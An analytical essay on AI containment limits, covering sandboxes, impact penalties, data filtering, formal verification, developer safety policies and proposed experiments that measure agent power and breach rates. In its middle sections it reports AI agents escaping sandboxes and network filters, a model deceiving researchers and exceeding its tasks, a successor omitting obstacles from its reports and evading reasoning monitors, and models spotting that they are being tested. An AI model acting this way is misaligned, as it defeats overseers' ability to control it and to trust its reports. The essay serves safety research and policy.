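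But a benchmark isn't always enough to attract researchers. SafeLife has tested for side effects since 2019, and the MACHIAVELLI games have measured power-seeking since 2023, but neither has attracted as many. Both use invented worlds, and a good score in a text adventure may not persuade anyone that an agent is safe to connect to a bank. Benchmarks can also distort the research they encourage. Retraining experiments have shown that a model can fail the multiple-choice questions and still have the knowledge in its parameters, so a field that competes on those scores may make less progress than it appears to.

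### Limits under other names

Some of the work that seems to be missing may have been published under other labels. Computer-security engineers were writing about confinement and least privilege decades before anyone called this AI safety. Unlearning first became popular because European Union privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased. People who count safety papers often put such research in other categories. Silva and Oduro, for example, classify most privacy research as ethics, where it accounts for 949 papers.

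Even the largest safety categories can include limits that aren't counted as limits. The KL penalty may be the most widely used built-in limit, but a paper that uses it to train a chatbot is classified as work on human feedback.

This explanation works well for limits on access and knowledge, but it is probably incomplete. A search of neighbouring fields would certainly find a great deal of research on sandboxes and permissions. It would probably find much less on keeping a highly capable agent from seeking power, because engineers in those fields have rarely had to worry about a program that might look for ways around its restrictions. Methods developed for other purposes may also fail against deliberate attempts to defeat them. For example, a method that removes one customer's address from a model doesn't have to withstand someone who is determined to put it back.

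### Did the field rightly move on?

A small number of papers isn't evidence of a mistake if the ideas were bad. Delaney and colleagues say that their paper counts can't identify good funding opportunities by themselves. A funder would also have to ask how promising the research is, whether it could do harm, and who is best placed to do it.

Researchers were arguably right to focus on training better behaviour rather than on limits. Impact penalties gave mixed results even in simple games. Quantilizers need a trustworthy base policy, and nobody knows how to obtain one for new kinds of work. Meanwhile, ordinary alignment methods have improved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, including how well they follow their developers' written specifications. If that continues, the focus on training may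 have been justified.

The same essay adds that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes of more capable models. The essay offers its author's intuitions, as its title indicates, but the break-ins of 2026, which involved some of the most capable models OpenAI and Anthropic had built, support the warning.

There is also little record of serious attempts at several of these limits that failed. There should be more if researchers had tried the limits properly and rejected them. Researchers have tried impact penalties only on agents, such as those in gridworlds and SafeLife, that were not capable enough to look for ways around them. Nobody has yet published measurements of a working version of Scientist AI, so it has not failed either. The case for moving on from conservative optimisation is stronger, because the theory itself predicts a loss of performance.

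Data filtering, which leaves dangerous material out of a model's training data, shows the danger of judging a limit by argument before testing it. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues thought filtering would probably work less well than unlearning. They reasonably expected that a model would infer the missing facts from what remained, and that removing too much would harm its general abilities. A year later, O'Brien and colleagues' small filtered models kept their general abilities and resisted retraining far longer than models with circuit breaking.

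## Whether developers would accept limits that cost them capability

Data filtering seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly, so a developer has little commercial reason to refuse it. But limits such as CaMeL and MONA can make an agent less useful. Better research may reduce this loss, but whether a company will accept what remains depends on its customers and rivals.

### Why a company might not go first

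Suppose two companies sell invoice agents, and only one requires a clerk to approve each payment. Buyers can see how many invoices each agent processes, but not how likely it is to empty their account, so they will probably choose the faster one. The careful company then earns less, buys less computing power and sells a weaker model the next year. Gwern's argument that agents will displace tools relies on the same competitive pressure.

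Anthropic also makes this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It writes that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so only enforcement can stop them. Carlsmith's two countries differed because each did best by copying the other. If AI companies are like those countries, a company would accept a limit that made its AI less capable once it could check that its rivals had accepted the limit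 too.

### Why a limit might pay for itself

On the other hand, customers don't want an agent that pays the wrong supplier, and incidents are expensive for the developer. Suppose a developer sells €1 billion of agent services a year, and a limit would reduce those sales by 5%, or €50 million a year. If the limit lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 10% to 4%, it saves the developer money on average when an incident would cost more than €50 million / 0.06, or about €830 million.

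This calculation counts only the developer's own losses. If an incident did €5 billion of damage to other people but cost the developer €200 million in fines and lost contracts, the limit would save the developer an average of €12 million a year, much less than it costs, and would save everyone else an average of €300 million a year. Strict liability, which Aguirre proposes, would narrow this gap, at least for harms a company could afford to pay for.

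The commercial case for accepting a limit is strongest when the limit prevents frequent errors that customers notice. It is weaker when the limit guards against a rare disaster, since an agent may sell well for years before the disaster happens. There is little public evidence from sales, because developers seldom offer the same agent with and without a limit. Developers' voluntary actions are better evidence of what they would accept.

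### A promise that Anthropic changed before it became expensive

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. That commitment could have tested the competition argument.

The promise had some effect while keeping it required little sacrifice. Anthropic (2026) reports that it introduced stronger protections against chemical and biological misuse in May 2025, at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". Within a few months of the first policy, its rivals OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also adopted broadly similar frameworks.

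In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause. One reason was that its tests could not clearly show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Another was that the political climate had turned against regulation. Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. As an example, it cited a report by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that it was not currently possible to protect a model's parameters from the most capable state hackers. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a further statement in which the company mentioned "heightened competition".

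Anthropic had said it would pause if a safeguard proved impossible, so that impossibility is an odd reason to drop the promise. It makes more sense together with the competition argument, because an indefinite pause would have left AI development to Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic now has one list of what it will do regardless of its rivals and another of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will follow the second list only if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

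thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless. A commenter in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that the original was clearly unconditional and that making it depend on rivals was a massive change. Anthropic replies that it always planned to revise the policy. Both can be true, but a promise that its maker can revise is weak evidence that the maker will accept a large cost. Anthropic changed this one before reaching the levels at which it expected the cost to rise, so nobody found out whether it would have paused.

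### Restricting the users and keeping the ability

OpenAI slowed work on its forthcoming model Astra because its own safety framework required it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level in computer security. Under the framework, OpenAI had to slow work on the model until it had suitable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models because of cyber risk.

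By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it would offer the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and then to more people doing defensive work. It had also trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

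OpenAI admitted that the safeguards would cause more friction than it wanted. They could slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to computer security. Anthropic had already restricted Claude Mythos Preview in a similar way, so two leading companies have accepted this kind of limit.

But OpenAI has limited only who may use Astra to write exploits. The company can still use Astra this way, and it can widen access later without training a new model. Data filtering would have taken the skill away from OpenAI as well as its customers. Anthropic's attempt to weaken the cyber skills of Claude Opus 4.7 is a rare example of a developer trying to limit the ability itself.

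According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts to exploit recently disclosed browser flaws, up from 31.5% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI responded with stricter limits on risky requests. It acknowledged that these limits blocked some legitimate research and made the new model less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

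This is some of the best evidence that a developer will accept a loss of capability that its customers notice, because companies seldom launch a flagship product that is worse than the previous one at a legitimate job. However, OpenAI also cut the price by 20% and advertised improvements in producing documents, spreadsheets and scientific work, so customers outside security had little reason to leave.

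### Pauses of a few weeks

OpenAI also limited its own training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and again after an agent got past a network filter in September. The table draws on the company's two accounts, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and two October news reports, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* and Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

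| What OpenAI limited | How long | What continued or came next |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and evaluations continued |
| Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | OpenAI restarted the run under new security rules but held back some smaller experiments |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Teams of agents tried to escape the training environment, and engineers fixed the flaws they found |
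| Live internet access during frontier training | No end date | Agents practise on a stored collection of web pages |

The company wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not put a figure on the cost. Automated systems now monitor the agents' reasoning and actions. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The company estimated that this monitoring takes computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use.

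That is a considerable expense, but a fast-moving company may be able to absorb it. OpenAI's 20% price cut on GPT-6.2 Astra came less than three months after it launched GPT-6 Astra. The two percentages measure different things, and the cut may partly reflect competition, but OpenAI could evidently afford both the expense and the cut.

The two main pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a seventh of the six months that Scher and colleagues estimate a Chinese company would need to catch up. The pauses show that OpenAI will give up several weeks of some of its most important work after a serious failure, but not that it would give up its lead. A few weeks could matter more against Anthropic, however, than against a company six months behind.

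It is hard to tell whether rivals followed OpenAI. Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But its own models had broken into real organisations, so it had reason to do this regardless of what OpenAI did.

OpenAI's ban on live internet access has lasted longer than any of the pauses. The company sells agents that browse the web, but it says that training and most evaluation don't need the live internet. If so, it may be giving up very little. OpenAI plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, and has not said what those safeguards would be.

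Outsiders also have trouble checking OpenAI's repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A rival willing to match OpenAI's limits would also have trouble checking them.

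### A cancelled model and its replacement

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had planned to launch the model in October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

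Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the scrapped model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. These are safety problems, but they are also reasons not to buy an agent. A company is unlikely to want an agent that handles invoices to open payroll records without permission and then leave this out of its report. The cancellation therefore fits the view that unreliable agents don't sell, and it doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that pleased its customers.

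OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the news of the cancellation. OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days away from selling shares to the public. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

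The omissions resemble one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much of GPT-6.1's problem OpenAI had fixed. GPT-6.2 was also OpenAI's first publicly released model to reach its "High" threshold for helping to improve AI systems. The delay gave OpenAI time to add safeguards but did not lead to a less capable product.

### Calls for a shared brake

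If companies fear losing ground by accepting limits first, their staff might prefer a limit that binds every company. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* later counted more than 1,290 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

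The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories want to be able to slow down if it ever becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for a pause now, so signing required no sacrifice from their employers. Still, their request would make little sense if they thought a company should race regardless of what its rivals did.

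Amodei went further in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. The evaluators could let each company check that the others were keeping a limit, though they don't limit a model by themselves. But a few days later Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down.

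On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. It attracted more companies than any of the other measures, perhaps because they committed to so little. Rivals have quickly matched one another's safety frameworks, evaluators and audits, but there is much less evidence that they will match a limit that makes a product worse or delays it.

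### What would settle the question

A good test would be whether a developer keeps a limit for at least one generation of models when the limit drives away customers or slows technical progress and a close rival openly operates without it. OpenAI's ban on live internet access in training could become such a test if a rival trained its agents on the live web and they became noticeably better at browsing. If OpenAI then lost business but kept the ban, the argument that competition keeps developers from accepting such limits would look much weaker.

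Lifting the ban would be consistent with OpenAI's stated plan if outside evaluators had first confirmed that the safeguards worked, but lifting it without that evidence soon after a rival's launch would suggest that competition drove the decision. The restrictions on GPT-6.2 could provide a similar test, since security firms can easily compare them with what other companies allow.

A developer could test the claim that unreliable agents don't sell by offering one group of business customers an agent with strict permissions and approvals, and a similar group the same agent with looser ones at the same price. It would then publish how many customers in each group renewed their contracts and how much each group lost to the agent's mistakes. If customers stayed with the stricter version, rivals would have a commercial reason to copy it.

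## Research that would make limits more reliable

Developers could more easily justify an expensive limit if they knew how much harm it prevented. They seldom know, because researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in small games, and companies have often discovered a sandbox's weaknesses only when an agent got out. Five experiments would give better evidence. A laboratory could run most of them in a simulated company with its own mailbox, ledger, bank and staff accounts, on machines with no internet connection. It should publish its thresholds for success before starting, because almost any result can look encouraging afterwards.

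### Measuring an agent's power in practice

In a gridworld, a computer can calculate an agent's power as an average over many goals. This is impractical for a language-model agent with access to email and passwords, so researchers have tested particular abilities instead. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities, cites tests of whether agents can copy themselves, resist shutdown or improve the software around them. These tests don't measure how much power an agent gains during an ordinary task, such as closing invoices.

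A laboratory could estimate an agent's power at a given moment by saving the state of a simulated company, including every permission the agent holds, and starting fresh agents from that state. Each fresh agent would get one goal from a list of 40, such as paying €5,000 to a certain account, reading the payroll, or still running an hour after a clerk presses stop. The laboratory would run ten attempts at each goal and use the share of the 400 attempts that succeed as its estimate.

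The laboratory then repeats this in a copy of the company where clerks did the morning's work and the agent did nothing. If fresh agents succeed 31% of the time after the agent's morning and 18% of the time after the clerks', the agent's gain is 13 percentage points. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would seldom produce a difference of more than about six points.

The laboratory should also measure the staff's power. Other agents could play the clerk and the manager, and try to stop the agent being tested, reverse a payment or restore a backup. These tests would reveal a helper program that takes control away from the company without changing the agent's own abilities.

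To check the measure, the laboratory could give the agent administrator rights in some runs and access to the canteen menu in others. A good measure would distinguish the two kinds of run at least 95% of the time. It would also rank the saved states in a similar order whichever half of the 40 goals the laboratory used, and that order would match how much damage human attackers could do from each state. If the two halves produced very different rankings, an agent's abilities in software would not rise and fall together the way Turner and colleagues found they do in gridworlds, and a penalty based on a few side goals would lose its main support.

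Even a good measure would give only a lower bound, because the fresh agents may miss a route. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about safety tests in general. They describe a partial remedy, which is to test a version of the model that its developer hasn't trained to refuse requests.

### Penalties and quantilizers at work

The simulated company could also replace the gridworld in tests of impact penalties. The laboratory would reward an agent for the share of a month's invoices it closed without a complaint, but leave it able to take shortcuts such as editing suppliers' bank details, switching off the approval step or launching a helper program. Making 400 attempts before every action would be far too slow, so the laboratory would train a small model on the saved states to predict how each action changes the agent's power and the staff's. The penalty would use these predictions.

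Overman and Bayati's overseers did only slightly better than a coin flip between a thorough patch and a cautious one, so the laboratory should include a similar comparison. The laboratory would choose at random between the unpenalised agent and a cautious default, with the odds set so that this mixture processed as many invoices correctly as the penalised agent. It would then compare how much money the mixture and the penalised agent each lost and how much power each gained.

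The penalty would succeed if it halved both kinds of harm, and still did so after the agent had trained for a long time to maximize reward with the penalty in place. If harm rose during that training while the predicted changes stayed small, the agent would have learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

A simple quantilizer would use a model trained on the clerks' records to rehearse ten full days of work in a copy of the company, then carry out the day with the best score. This makes any course of action at most ten times as likely as it is under the model. That bound needs no experiment, but it is uncertain how closely the model resembles the clerks. If clerks pay some invoice twice on 1% of days but the model does so on 3%, the quantilizer could do it on up to 30% of days, which is 30 times the clerks' rate.

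The laboratory would measure this ratio in ordinary weeks and in weeks that include events the records don't contain, such as a supplier's bankruptcy. It would hire clerks to work through the same weeks. The method would succeed if the ratio stayed below ten in both kinds of week and the agent did about as well as a clerk does on the best day out of ten. If the ratio rose sharply in the weeks with unfamiliar events, that would support Cohen and colleagues' objection to relying on imitation. The clerks couldn't work enough days to reveal very rare disasters, so the experiment would have to count common mistakes. Rehearsal helps only if the simulated suppliers reply much as real ones do.

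### Filtering when the agent can search

Bengio and colleagues write that researchers don't yet understand which kinds of capability can be limited by filtering training data. The open-book test that O'Brien and colleagues ran was also much easier than real research.

A better experiment would filter four subjects out of the training data, from narrow to broad: plant viruses (a harmless stand-in for weapons-related biology), attacks that exploit memory errors in software, running password and permission systems, and persuasion. The laboratory would train an unfiltered model and four filtered ones at each of three sizes. Every model would then attempt tasks with and without the same offline library. The tasks would require it to draw on one, five or 20 documents and recover from a planted mistake.

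The main result would be how much of the filter's effect remains when the models can search the library. Suppose the unfiltered model solves 60% of the tasks without the library and 70% with it, while the filtered model solves 10% without it and 50% with it. The library narrows the gap from 50 points to 20, so 40% of the protection remains. Filtering would succeed for a subject if at least half the gap remained on the 20-document tasks at the largest size, and scores on ordinary office work fell by less than two points. It would fail if search closed the gap, or if the filter made the agent worse at everything.

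Plant viruses would probably pass, but persuasion probably wouldn't. Permission systems are the most informative case, because an agent trying to escape needs to understand them and one that processes invoices mostly doesn't.

The laboratory should also record how much each agent reads. If a filtered agent has to open 40 pages about password systems before it can attack such a system, the operator has time to notice, so a filter that only slows an agent down could still be useful alongside a monitor.

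This experiment needs 15 training runs, and Bengio and colleagues warn that such work is expensive, slow and prone to error. Roland and colleagues' removable modules might reduce the number to three, one for each size, though some knowledge could leak out of the modules.

### Proving that a boundary holds

Guaranteed-safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to replace some of this testing with proof. It requires a specification of exactly what must not happen and a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings behave. A proof shows that the specification holds in every situation the world model allows, or gives an upper bound on the probability that the specification is violated.

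Bengio and colleagues say that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier models behave. But engineers could prove something about the boundary around an agent, which is ordinary software. Suppose every payment passes through a gateway, and the specification says that unsigned payments must never total more than €10,000 in any 60 minutes. Let S be the total of unsigned payments in the last 60 minutes. The gateway releases an unsigned payment p only if

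S + p ≤ €10,000

Immediately after each payment, the total for the past hour is within the cap. Between payments, the total can only fall, as old payments drop out of the hour. It therefore never exceeds the cap. This proof covers every possible request, so it doesn't require a model of the agent.

Real software can break this argument in ways that tests easily miss. If S is €9,500 and two requests for €500 arrive together, two parts of the program may each read the old total and approve one request, which brings the total to €10,500. A proof about the actual program would have to rule this out. Its world model would have to include the operating system, the clock and the rules for changing the cap, and the proof would not guarantee the cap if someone could pay suppliers by another route.

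A broader specification needs a much larger world model. To prove that no payment will bankrupt a supplier, engineers would have to model the supplier's finances. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for the British research programme she directs, Nora Ammann expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, the parts people have to trust will increasingly be the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that help people find mistakes in them.

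Formally verifying the boundary has a good precedent. In HACMS, an American defence programme, formally verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The obstacle, Ammann writes, is that the effort of writing proofs has grown steeply with system size. She hopes AI can now do much of this work, since a small, trusted program can check a proof regardless of who or what produced it.

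To test whether a machine-checked proof makes a gateway harder to breach, a laboratory could build two gateways to the same specification, one with ordinary testing and one with such a proof. Human attackers and strong models would get the same time, tools and reward for breaking each. The laboratory would count the breaches and trace each one to a bad proof, a false assumption or a gap in the specification. It would also record how many hours of expert work each thousand lines of verified code took.

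The method would succeed if nobody broke the proved property while its assumptions held, the verified gateway suffered far fewer breaches overall, and the proof work grew roughly in proportion to the amount of code. If attackers got the money out of both companies equally often by going around the gateway, the proof would be correct but of little use.

### Does each limit weaken as models improve?

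If limits are only a stopgap, more capable agents should get past the same limit more often. Recorded escapes are a poor test of this, because companies change their models and their defences at the same time. A laboratory would need to keep a set of limits fixed, such as a network filter, a payment gateway and a manager who approves requests, and test several generations of models against them with the same tools and computing budget. Developers would have to keep their old models available.

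Each model would make 1,000 attempts against each limit under instructions to break it, which tests what the model can do. In a separate set of runs it would get an ordinary task that the limit obstructs, which tests what it tends to do. The laboratory could place the models on a scale of ability such as h, the length in hours of the software tasks they can complete, and fit

log-odds of a breach = a + b × log₂(h)

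The important number is b, the increase in the log-odds of a breach each time the task length doubles. If b is zero, the limit works equally well against weak and capable models. Suppose models with task lengths of two, four and eight hours break a filter in 1%, 2% and 4% of attempts. Then b is about 0.7, and the formula predicts a breach rate of about 8% at 16 hours and 26% at 64 hours.

The laboratory should publish the prediction for the next model before testing that model. A limit would pass if the breach rate stayed acceptably low even at the highest plausible value of b, and if the next model's result fell within the predicted range. If the breach rate jumped from 4% to 60%, the limit would fail, and so would the method, because the jump would show that results from past models are a poor guide to the next.

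Models can also spoil the experiment by recognising that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that Claude 4.6 remarked on this so often during Apollo Research's tests that the testers didn't consider the results reliable evidence of alignment. To check whether a model is hiding its ability, the laboratory could include some limits with flaws that weaker models have already exploited. If a stronger model failed to break those, it would probably be hiding its ability, and its good behaviour elsewhere would be weak evidence of alignment.

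### From results to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. It starts with a precise claim, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. Nuclear and aviation engineers have long used similar methods, but Bengio and colleagues say that structured risk assessment is not yet common in AI.

The company might claim that its invoice agent has less than a 0.1% chance of losing more than €1 million in a year. A cautious case assumes that the agent will try to. Suppose it can succeed only by escaping its sandbox and also defeating the payment gateway. The trials across models might support an upper estimate of 5% a year for the escape. For the gateway, the company might allow 1% for the chance that some assumption behind the proof is false. If the failures are independent, the risk is

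0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

This is within the limit, but one stolen administrator password might open both. If the chance of such a theft is 0.2% a year, the total rises to about 0.25% and the case fails. The company would then gain more from protecting the password than from strengthening the sandbox.

The other experiments support different parts of the argument. Measurements of power show how much damage could follow an escape. Filtering results can help show that the agent lacks the skill for a certain attack, but only with a library like the one in the test. Results on penalties could justify a lower estimate of how often the agent will try to cause harm, though a cautious reviewer might give them no weight, since training may have failed. The case applies only to models no stronger than those in the trials. If the trials covered models up to 16 hours, the company would need a new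 case before it installed a stronger model.

### What has priority, and who pays

The Singapore Consensus lists the most urgent research directions for each area of policy, without ranking them in order. It lists sandboxing for agents in the economy, and data filtering for biological weapons and open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues call data filtering the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from open-weight models. The list for loss of control includes tests of whether models can and would undermine human control. Formal proof appears in the main text but not among the urgent directions, which also don't include impact penalties or quantilizers.

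The emphasis has also moved toward coping with failures. The 2025 edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) treated society's resilience as one part of control. The 2026 edition makes it a fourth main area, because rising misuse and malfunctions show that prevention isn't enough.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has made a similar change to its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. It had planned to spend £18 million on specialised AI for a "gatekeeper", which would let a powerful AI act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. It redirected the money to tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple, who then directed the programme, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann adds that timely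 international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The programme is due to end in 2027, and its current work is close to the gateway experiment. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams, at about £2.5–3.5 million each, to build security software with machine-checked proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. *ARIA Scaling Trust* describes another ARIA programme, which offers £2–3 million to research centres and £100,000–£300,000 to smaller projects to turn evidence about security into provable guarantees.

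The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a research fund whose partners include governments, companies and charities. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two aims for the fund, the first of which is to prevent dangerous actions even when an AI attempts them. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports £27 million in total funding, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and more than 800 applications. It describes only three of the 60 projects, including LawZero's Scientist AI, so it doesn't show how much of the money supports research on limits.

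The average grant, about £450,000, could pay for a good study of agents' power but probably not for 15 training runs. AISI said in February that another round would open in the summer, but by August its *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme in 2026 was unlikely. AISI's separate Challenge Fund offers £50,000–£200,000 per project, according to its *Grants*.

Private money mostly reaches this work through shared funds. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences also support the Alignment Project, though AISI doesn't say how much each gave. AI developers and philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with over $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists, among the recipients, groups that test whether agents can carry out cyberattacks or other steps toward large-scale harm. Those tests could help measure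 an agent's power, but they don't strengthen limits on it.

### Would better limits encourage riskier systems?

A company that trusts its sandbox may put a more dangerous agent inside it, or run more agents. Suppose a better limit lowers the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.2% per agent each year, and companies respond by running 600 agents instead of 100. The expected number of serious accidents rises from 1 to 1.2 a year. Bengio and colleagues warn that methods for overseeing very intelligent systems could help developers build systems that people can't reliably monitor. They also caution against "safetywashing", or using safety to justify work that has no net safety benefit.

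Some supporters of this research want it to increase the use of AI. Ammann says one harm of weak verification is that useful applications go unused because people don't trust them. The Singapore Consensus describes doubts about agents' reliability and security as a barrier to adoption. If the research succeeds, companies will probably use more agents and give them more access.

One reply is that companies are already deploying capable agents with weak limits, so withholding better limits wouldn't keep the number of agents at 100. Regulators could also cap total risk instead of the risk per agent. If they allowed an expected 0.5 accidents a year, companies could run 50 agents at the old accident rate or 250 at the new one, so the better limit would allow more useful work without increasing expected accidents. But this requires an enforceable cap and an honest estimate of the accident rate,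 and without them the objection remains strong.

The objection also applies less to research that measures limits than to research that strengthens them. If a laboratory found that search undid most of a filter's effect, or that breaches doubled with each new model, developers would have a reason to give agents less access. Researchers could check how companies respond to better limits by recording their agents' permissions before they install a verified gateway and again a year later. If the companies had raised their payment caps enough to increase their expected losses, the better limit would have made them less safe.
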